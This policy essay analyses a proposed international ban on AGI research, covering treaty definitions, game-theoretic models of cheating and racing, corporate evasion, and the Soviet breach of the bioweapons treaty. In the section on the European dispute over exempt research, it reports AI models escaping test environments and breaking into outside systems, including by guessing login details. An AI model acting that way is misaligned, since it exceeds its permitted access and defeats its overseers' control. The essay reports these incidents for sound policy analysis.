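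Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and open it to an international body, the Research Controls division, and prevent "prohibited" research. The article names four kinds of work but leaves the division to decide later which are controlled and which are prohibited. Someone designing a faster AI chip could not tell from the treaty whether the work would be illegal or only supervised.

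The difference matters because the treaty also forbids people to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues made this list long so that nobody could evade the ban by splitting a project among countries, for example by having a company in one country hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. But the list might also apply to university lecturers, because ordinary machine-learning courses teach students to make training more efficient, and the article does not specify whether the ban on teaching covers methods that were public before the treaty.

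The division would answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies, and it could move it as the field changed. Some flexibility is unavoidable. Scher and colleagues already mention brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms, older rule-based AI and consumer hardware that trains models efficiently as work the treaty might have to restrict later. But if the boundary can move, a doctoral student could start a legal project and find it prohibited before finishing the thesis.

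The treaty sets numerical limits on computation, but it doesn't put numbers on "significantly" or "dramatically", so small savings can escape restriction and still add up. Nobody would call a 2% cut in the computation needed for training dramatic, but 55 such savings, if they all work together, cut it by two-thirds. That is a year's progress at the rate Scher and colleagues want to stop. The division could restrict every 2% improvement, but it would then be supervising a large part of ordinary software engineering.

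### Six projects for the reviewers

Suppose that the treaty is in force and the division receives six proposals.

Suppose a ban exempts medical diagnosis but restricts research on training methods for general-purpose AI, and a hospital team develops an optimiser that trains its chest-scan model with a tenth of the computation. Nothing in the optimiser is specific to scans, so it might reduce the computation needed to train a chatbot by as much. One reviewer approves the work because the team's model only reads scans, while another applies the restriction because the method might have general use. They could resolve the disagreement by testing the optimiser on a chatbot, but that experiment might itself be restricted research.

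A student has written a paper on compressing a finished language model so that it runs on a phone. The same clause covers reductions in the computation needed to *develop* general-purpose AI. Running a model is not developing it, so a reviewer who reads the clause literally approves the paper. Another reviewer cites Scher and colleagues' commentary on the article, which includes advances in inference (running a model) among the work to prohibit. Some kinds of training also require developers to run the model millions of times, so reducing the computation needed to run it can reduce the computation needed to train it.

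Three clinics want to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, and a computer scientist has designed a way to do it over ordinary internet connections. The clinics have no interest in superintelligence, but whether the research is allowed under the clause on scattered training depends on what the method would enable, whatever its inventors want. The reviewers have to guess whether a method that works for three clinics would also work for 300 hidden clusters of chips.

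The treaty's restrictions on designing "AI chips" could also block a more efficient graphics processor for gaming laptops. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by features such as a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. Gaming chips usually lack that memory, but many have the circuits because games now use small neural networks to sharpen the picture. Approval would therefore depend on whether the reviewer requires both features or thinks the circuits alone are enough to make the processor an AI chip.

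A neuroscience laboratory plans to simulate part of a mouse's brain to study epilepsy. The article also covers approaches to AI other than machine learning, and its commentary mentions mapping the brain's connections as a possible route to superintelligence. That route looks long, since the complete wiring diagram biologists published in 2024 was of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has some 86 billion. Most reviewers would probably treat the project as exempt medical research, but a cautious one might object that a method copied from brains could need so little computation that limits on chips would not contain it.

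In the last proposal, a university group wants to know how a language model represents facts, such as which parameters affect its answer about the capital of France. None of the four clauses mentions studying an existing model, so the reviewers have little to disagree about at first. Suppose the group then discovers that most of the parameters contribute nothing to factual recall. Developers could use this finding to build a smaller model with the same knowledge, and the reviewers might well disagree about whether the group may publish it.

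I chose borderline cases. In each one, the reviewers could agree on every detail of the project and still disagree on the ruling, because it depends on what other people might do with the results.

 

Much of the research at frontier companies is openly meant to make general-purpose models more capable, and reviewers could easily classify it. Article VIII plainly covers a company that wants to train a larger chatbot with a new method, but not a shop that wants an existing chatbot to answer its customers. The article could therefore still restrict much AGI research even if its boundary were vague. The vagueness would mainly help people who want to keep working on AGI and can choose how to describe their projects.

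### Safety research that makes models more capable

Supporters of a ban have a reason to want safety research to continue. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, and some of the best-known safety research has also made models more useful and capable.

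In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. They saw it as a step towards AI that does what people want, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied a version to GPT-3 and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The company then used the approach to make ChatGPT. A reviewer in 2017 could have accurately described the work as safety research and approved it, or as a better way to train general-purpose AI and restricted it.

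Research into how models work can also help people design new ones. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look for an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. They wanted to understand models to make them safer. Later that year a group including researchers at Stanford used a test based on induction heads while designing H3, a faster alternative to the transformer for long texts.

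If the treaty exempted safety research, companies could move capability work into their safety teams, often without having to lie. Without an exemption, the treaty would slow the research meant to end the halt. The "controlled" class is a reasonable compromise because it would let safety researchers study existing models under supervision and let the division read their results before publication. But fewer outsiders could then check the results, a serious drawback because governments would use those results to decide whether superintelligence is safe to build.

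### The European dispute over exempt research

Legislators often leave research out of technology laws. The European Union's AI Act, for example, defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, developers' duties to document, test and secure their models and to report serious incidents therefore seem to begin only when they put a model on the EU market.

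The exclusion became important after AI models escaped during testing in summer 2026. An OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. In September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, partly by guessing login details.

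The European Commission's AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that its questions to developers included whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. In October, the lawyer Barry Scannell said in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU's AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

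Others read the Act more broadly. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release to the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats the Hugging Face incident as reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December, and that people familiar with the plans thought the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

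The lawyers are arguing about a fairly clear boundary, since a company normally knows when it put a model on sale. A ban on AGI research could not use that boundary, because a laboratory could build the forbidden system, keep it in-house and call all of the work research. A ban with no research exemption would cover the student with the compression paper. Legislators could instead exempt small experiments. That would protect most students and academics, but it could also allow work like the small experiments that produced the transformer.

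### How far review boards could help

Most sciences manage vague borders without a perfect definition. University ethics boards decide which experiments on people may go ahead, and biosafety committees do the same for work with dangerous microbes. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to guidelines on combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The American agency that guards nuclear secrets routinely rules on borderline information. By this argument, Article VIII needs only a competent board, which could answer questions in advance and build up a body of rulings.

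The board could decide cases that the law's text leaves open, and it would not have to catch everyone who broke the law. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and they suggest that governments start with controls on funding and publication. A researcher who cannot get a grant for a doubtful project, or publish the result, will often choose another project.

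Biologists usually know when their work needs approval. A biosafety committee can work from a list of microbes, and a laboratory knows whether it has any of them. An ethics board has jurisdiction once a study involves human participants. A programmer improving an optimiser has no comparable signal, so either the programmer has to recognise the danger alone or a review board has to look at nearly everything.

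Boards also disagree about finished papers. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Two committees choosing at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on about 35%. The NeurIPS committees were judging quality, and danger is probably harder to judge because it requires a forecast. In biology, an American advisory board reviewed two already completed experiments in 2011 that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, and recommended that journals withhold details of them. Three months later, after revisions, it unanimously supported publishing one paper and split 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the other.

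AI researchers would make discoveries by accident too, and the draft treaty requires each country to have a secure system for reporting and containing them. Containment would be difficult when the discovery is an idea that fits on one page. The board's rulings could also leak such ideas. Researchers need published reasons to predict the next decision, but readers could learn which method to try from a clear explanation of why it is too dangerous. If the board kept its reasons secret, honest researchers would have to guess how it would rule.

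An ethics board can usually rely on its university to enforce its rulings, but the Research Controls division would answer to the United States and China, either of which could veto its decisions. If American laboratories found a cheaper training method and the division wanted to prohibit it, the United States could veto the prohibition while its laboratories kept using the method. China could do the same for its own laboratories.

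## Why states and firms would be tempted to cheat

Suppose the United States and China sign a ban on AGI research. Each government can comply, or cheat by running a covert project, and neither can be sure what the other has chosen. Two standard models of this situation from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lead to very different conclusions about whether the ban would last.

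### Two models of the same treaty

The table shows what one side gets in each model. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| This side | Other side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies | 4 | 4 |
| Cheats | Complies | 6 | 3 |
| Cheats | Cheats | 1 | 1 |
| Complies | Cheats | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that cheats while its partner complies scores 6 instead of 4, because it alone ends up with AGI. If the partner cheats, cheating scores 1 and complying scores 0. Each government therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat, and each scores 1 instead of the 4 it would have scored if both had complied.

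The assurance game changes only the payoff for cheating on an honest partner, which falls to 3, perhaps because the leaders are afraid of what they would be building. Complying together brings 4, so each government would rather comply if the other does. But complying alone still brings 0, the worst result, so each has to estimate the probability, q, that its partner will comply. Complying brings 4q on average, while cheating brings 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Complying is better if q is above one half.

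Critics of a ban usually think of the situation as something like a prisoner's dilemma, and supporters as something like an assurance game. They disagree mainly about how much a government would gain by secretly building AGI while its rival obeyed the ban.

### What detection and penalties add

If inspectors catch a cheater with probability p, and a cheater who is caught incurs a penalty F, then cheating on an honest partner in the prisoner's dilemma yields 6 − pF on average. Complying is better if pF is more than 2. A penalty above 4 is therefore enough if inspectors catch half of all covert projects, but if they catch one in ten, it has to be above 20, which is five times what the whole agreement is worth to either side.

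In the assurance game, complying is better if 4q is more than 1 + 2q − pF, which means q must be more than (1 − pF)/2. An expected penalty (pF) of 0.5 therefore lowers the trust required (q) from one half to one quarter. If inspectors catch one project in ten, a penalty of 5 is enough to achieve this. The same inspections and penalty would hardly matter in the prisoner's dilemma.

These sums assume somebody imposes the penalty. Courts can penalise a company, but they cannot jail a government. A state would mostly have to fear its partner's reaction, such as sanctions or a restarted AGI programme, and a partner that is also cheating cannot threaten much. If only a government that cheats on an honest partner is penalised, and pF is 3, the 6 in the prisoner's dilemma becomes a 3 and the other numbers stay the same, which gives exactly the assurance game. Good inspection can remove the temptation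 to cheat on an honest partner, but each government still has to believe its partner is honest.

Inspectors also have to catch a covert project before it succeeds, because once a country has built a superintelligence that it can control, its rivals may have no way to punish it. So p has to be the chance of catching the project in time, which may be a good deal lower than the chance of catching it eventually.

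### How suspicion can undo an agreement that both sides want

Suppose that both governments are in the assurance game, without inspectors, and that each will comply only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to comply. Each sees a 30% chance that the other's leaders are determined to cheat. If that were the only risk, the chance of compliance would be 70%, and both would comply. But each also sees a 30% chance that a well-meaning partner would cheat in self-defence, out of distrust. The probability that the partner complies is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so both governments cheat, even though neither wanted to break the treaty. Each will take the other's covert project as proof that it was right to cheat.

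*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each keep developing a technology or stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm would like to stop if the other does, but suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, both firms always race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable, meaning neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If trust is high, two rational firms will almost never race forever.

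At least two heads of AI companies have described their own position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

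In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster detection can make firms less likely to stop. A firm that will quickly find out when its rival stops loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, so both may wait. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first eliminate the outcome in which both stop at once, and restore it only when detection becomes very fast. This suggests that a treaty should set a date on which everyone stops, so that nobody has to go first.

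A ban would also have to bind more than two parties. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each programme had a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all 72 complied would be a little under half. Most of the 72 probably had no realistic prospect of building AGI, so the relevant number is smaller, but it may grow if better algorithms make AGI cheaper to build.

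### Racing by cutting precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with no ban, which is roughly what would follow if a ban broke down. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

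The mathematics is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains seε/µ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has an extra ε chance of disaster, so it loses ε/n.

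Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain from further cuts equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams (n = 5), µ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), the safety level s is 0.4 and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 20%. With two teams at full enmity, the risk is zero. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed.

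Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1. The risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader also knows how close its rival is. It can then afford a safety level of only its lead divided by e, so in a very close race it takes almost no precautions. (When enmity is low and precautions matter a lot for speed, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

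This does not necessarily count against inspections, because the teams in this model choose their precautions once and cannot stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where firms can watch each other and respond, hidden progress makes restraint harder. Even so, inspectors should probably report whether a country is complying and reveal as little as possible about how close it is to AGI.

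In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster but could lose them their winnings. Players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. Once both players had chosen it, they tended to continue, and unsafe choices were common even when the risk was highest. Governments may not behave like players in an experiment, but a country that thinks it is losing may well be the hardest to hold to a ban.

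### The trust dilemma

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this assumption and argues that it makes racing a bad idea. A nuclear-armed state would have good reason to attack a rival's data centres before the rival gained such an advantage. The advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of a superintelligence that could defeat any foreign army could also overpower their own government.

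Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would rather hold back if their rivals do. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides comply, 2 if it cheats while its rival complies, 1 if both cheat and 0 if it alone complies (reading their table in the order that fits their text). With these payoffs, a state should comply if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Even poor verification might therefore be enough.

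The one-ninth threshold for trust depends heavily on the payoff of 10, which is invented. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, warns that only the order of such payoffs means much. The order shows that some level of trust short of certainty would be enough, but not whether that level is 11% or 95%.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will choose to build. By this reasoning, a government holds back only if it thinks its rival is less likely to build superintelligence than its own project is to go wrong. Leaders who are very confident in their engineers would therefore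 need to be very confident that their rival won't build it.

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the danger is much greater than 10%. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he calls the competition a "suicide race", in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line", because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He also expects controllable "tool AI" to provide most of the benefits people hope for, which would make AGI easier to give up. MIRI takes a similar view of the danger, and two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. If they are right, a country that cheated and built AGI first would gain nothing from it.

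The payoff table shows how dangerous a secret project would have to be for this argument to hold. Suppose that the project ends in disaster with probability d, and that disaster is worth 0. The expected payoff from cheating on an honest partner is then 6(1 − d), which is less than the 4 from complying if d is above one third. Above that threshold, a government has no reason to cheat on an honest partner, even if there are no inspectors.

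But governments act on the risk they believe in. A government that thinks d is 10% expects 5.4 from cheating, so it is still in a prisoner's dilemma even if the true figure is 90%. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate its power. Some leaders might also accept the danger knowingly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that, faced with a choice between losing and risking everyone's death, "some might take that gamble". Armstrong and colleagues left such people out of their model by capping enmity at 1.

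I think this is the most important disagreement about states' motives. Evidence that convinced both governments of the danger would help a ban more than modestly better inspections would. If it convinced only one, the other would still have strong reasons to cheat.

### How much openness governments would accept

Trust would be easier if each side could inspect the other's laboratories. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between openness and security. Inspectors have to see enough to reassure their own government but not so much that they endanger the country they are inspecting. A country that opens a data centre to prove that nobody is training a forbidden model there might reveal which military systems use the same chips. In the assurance game, the agreement is worth 4 and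 a race is worth 1. If inspections would expose secrets worth more than 3 to a government, it would rather race.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the trade-off is worst for technologies whose civilian and military uses look alike and which are deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Their chapter in Kreps and colleagues' collection puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it has both traits. Inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the system. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. That might make some weapons easier to limit, but it would leave AGI research legal.

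Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They think a superintelligence project would be an exception because it would need the largest data centres and no economy can depend on a system that nobody has built. Governments could also protect their secrets by keeping those data centres separate from military ones.

This argument is reasonable for large training runs but much weaker for research, which is so mixed in with ordinary software work that inspectors would see many commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

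### What the United States and China are likely to want

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, writes in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". His main example is climate policy, where countries signed agreements and then withdrew, revised their targets or missed them. He expects an AI agreement to do worse because AI brings military power as well as wealth, and because groups from oncologists to farmers would press governments to relax the rules. A ban that exempted medicine and other specific applications, as MIRI's draft does, would reduce some of that pressure.

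Climate change fits the prisoner's dilemma well because a country gets all the benefit of burning its own coal and suffers only a small part of the damage, but a country that lost control of a superintelligence would suffer at once. Whether compliance is "cheap" in Koonin's sense therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think AGI is. His other argument, which is harder to answer, is that open societies would really comply and others could see it, while closed societies could choose whether to comply and no one could verify it, so a ban would mainly hold back the more trustworthy side.

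Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and say that China would sign an agreement intending to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that Chinese organisations ignored it. They add that China, which is behind in advanced models and chips, would gain by slowing everyone else while it caught up.

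Some of the article's evidence is about smuggling. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. (According to a footnote, an AI model wrote most of this part of the article.) But China never agreed to the American export rules that restricted the chips, so the case is weak evidence of how China would treat a promise of its own. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is a better precedent for the article's argument.

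In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also starts from the fact that China is behind, but he thinks this makes it a good time to negotiate, and he urges a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. He says the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it had caught up with the United States, whereas China needs to talk now because its weakness leaves it open to an American attack. He estimates that Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, gave the United States an advantage of at least six months. He fears that Beijing might respond by seizing control of Taiwan's chip industry.

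Ferguson gives a good reason for China to sign an agreement, but it may not be a reason to keep complying once China has caught up. Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to sign. But China might negotiate in the same way whether or not it intended to comply, so the United States would learn very little from its signature.

Chinese officials have said publicly that AI is dangerous. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to always remain under human control. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chen Yixin, the head of state security, called in a Party journal for more work on preventing "potential risks from frontier technologies" (quoted in Ferguson). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as an attempt to set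 the rules in China's favour.

None of these statements commits China to giving up AGI, and under a 2017 plan the government aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But the statements make it more likely that Beijing sees some danger in AGI.

American statements would hardly reassure Beijing either. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have set up a *voluntary* review of new models. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that". He signed a weaker version in June. A Chinese analyst could use this to argue that Washington would never keep a ban, much as Dodge and Hochberg argue about Beijing.

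### How a company could get around a ban

A company complies if the expected penalty, pF, is more than the profit from cheating. Unlike a government, it faces courts that can make it pay, but it cannot lose more than it has. If its managers expect it to go bankrupt when a rival gets ahead, the threat of dissolution will not deter them much, and the threat of prison is likely to matter more to them.

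Most companies would probably try to stay within the letter of the law. Besides relabelling its work, a company could stop just under a limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its restricted A100 that exchanged data at 400. This was legal, but the government tightened the rule a year later. A developer could similarly train a series of models just below the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. It would need approval for those runs, however, so the authorities would know about them.

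A company could also move abroad, or use computers there. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. A company that moved to a country outside the treaty would struggle to get enough chips for frontier training, since treaty members would not sell them there. A dozen researchers whose work needs only small experiments could move much more easily.

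Competition between firms would also help the authorities. A company that obeys the ban could lose a lot if a rival cheats, so it would have a strong incentive to report cheating. It is also unusually well placed to notice, because it hires the rival's former employees, competes for the same chips and understands what a sudden improvement in a product means.

### The companies' calls for a slower pace in 2026

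On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. Companies in an assurance game would be expected to make such statements, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma might make them too, because they give up almost nothing by voicing support.

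*Cooperating against Catastrophe* asks when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. (The full model also allows the risk to grow with the distance.) A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The outcome depends on how large the risk is:

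- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is stable and racing at all times is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so firms would slow down at a lower level of risk. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because if firms can hide a new model for a while before deploying it, mutual racing is always one of the stable outcomes. In the middle range, a safe pace then lasts only if the delay is short, since a longer delay gives a firm a bigger lead before its rival responds.

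In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company did not make this conditional on its rivals doing the same. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, which a research ban would have to stop. For anything larger, Amodei wants legislation that would bind all the frontier companies, and he opposes a general pause. His example suggests that a leading company will accept a short delay alone and might accept a longer one if its rivals had to as well, but it is weak evidence that any company would accept a ban.

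Private agreements to slow down may also conflict with competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs regarded the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement among competitors. To trust each other, the companies would have to share their plans and check that everyone had slowed down, and courts tend to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back products. Ferguson's proposal for a binding agreement to stop publicly releasing more advanced models could face the same objection. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. A law ordering every company to slow down would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

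David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. That may be partly true. A rule that slows everyone down helps the leading company most, and a small competitor would find outside testing and risk assessments harder to afford. But a company that profits from a rule has more reason to obey it and to report rivals who do not. The greater worry is that the company might support the rule only while it is ahead.

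## What happened when research was banned before

The payoffs in the game-theory models are invented, so this section looks at what people did under real restrictions on science. None of those restrictions covered anything quite like AGI. Biology and cryptography come closest, because in both fields harmful and harmless research rely on much the same ideas and equipment.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

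President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its own, proposed a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a Red Cross (ICRC) overview, explains that the ban is not absolute. For example, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

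The promise that members make in the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in written testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspection, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

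At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical business. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some were reserve factories that could have started making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he defected in 1992, told Congress that more than 60,000 people worked in the programme in the late 1980s, about 32,000 of them in Biopreparat (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the programme's standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, gives a total of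 65,000, including support staff.

The treaty allowed peaceful work, so the programme could disguise its weapons research as peaceful. Alibek described overseeing plans to conceal research on smallpox. Officials would move the country's official smallpox collection to an institute already working on smallpox weapons, which would explain why the virus was there. Its scientists would map the virus's genes, which also had a legitimate purpose. They would then do most of their experiments on close relatives of the virus, such as monkeypox, and call the genetic engineering vaccine research. To recognise this as weapons research, an inspector would have needed to know what the scientists meant to do next.

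Foreign governments had clues about the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about the cause for more than a decade. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the program's main institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

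Exposure did not end the programme. American and British leaders and diplomats raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, and Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Foreign inspectors visited some sites in 1991, and Alibek said his side hid the evidence as best it could. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russian negotiators stalled talks on access to the military laboratories until the talks ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

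Soviet officials also had a reason, or at least an excuse, to think the Americans were cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that a secret programme continued, and they stopped only in mid-1971. In their standard 2012 history, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported.

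Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews and noted that the Central Committee papers he had seen did not mention the deception. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

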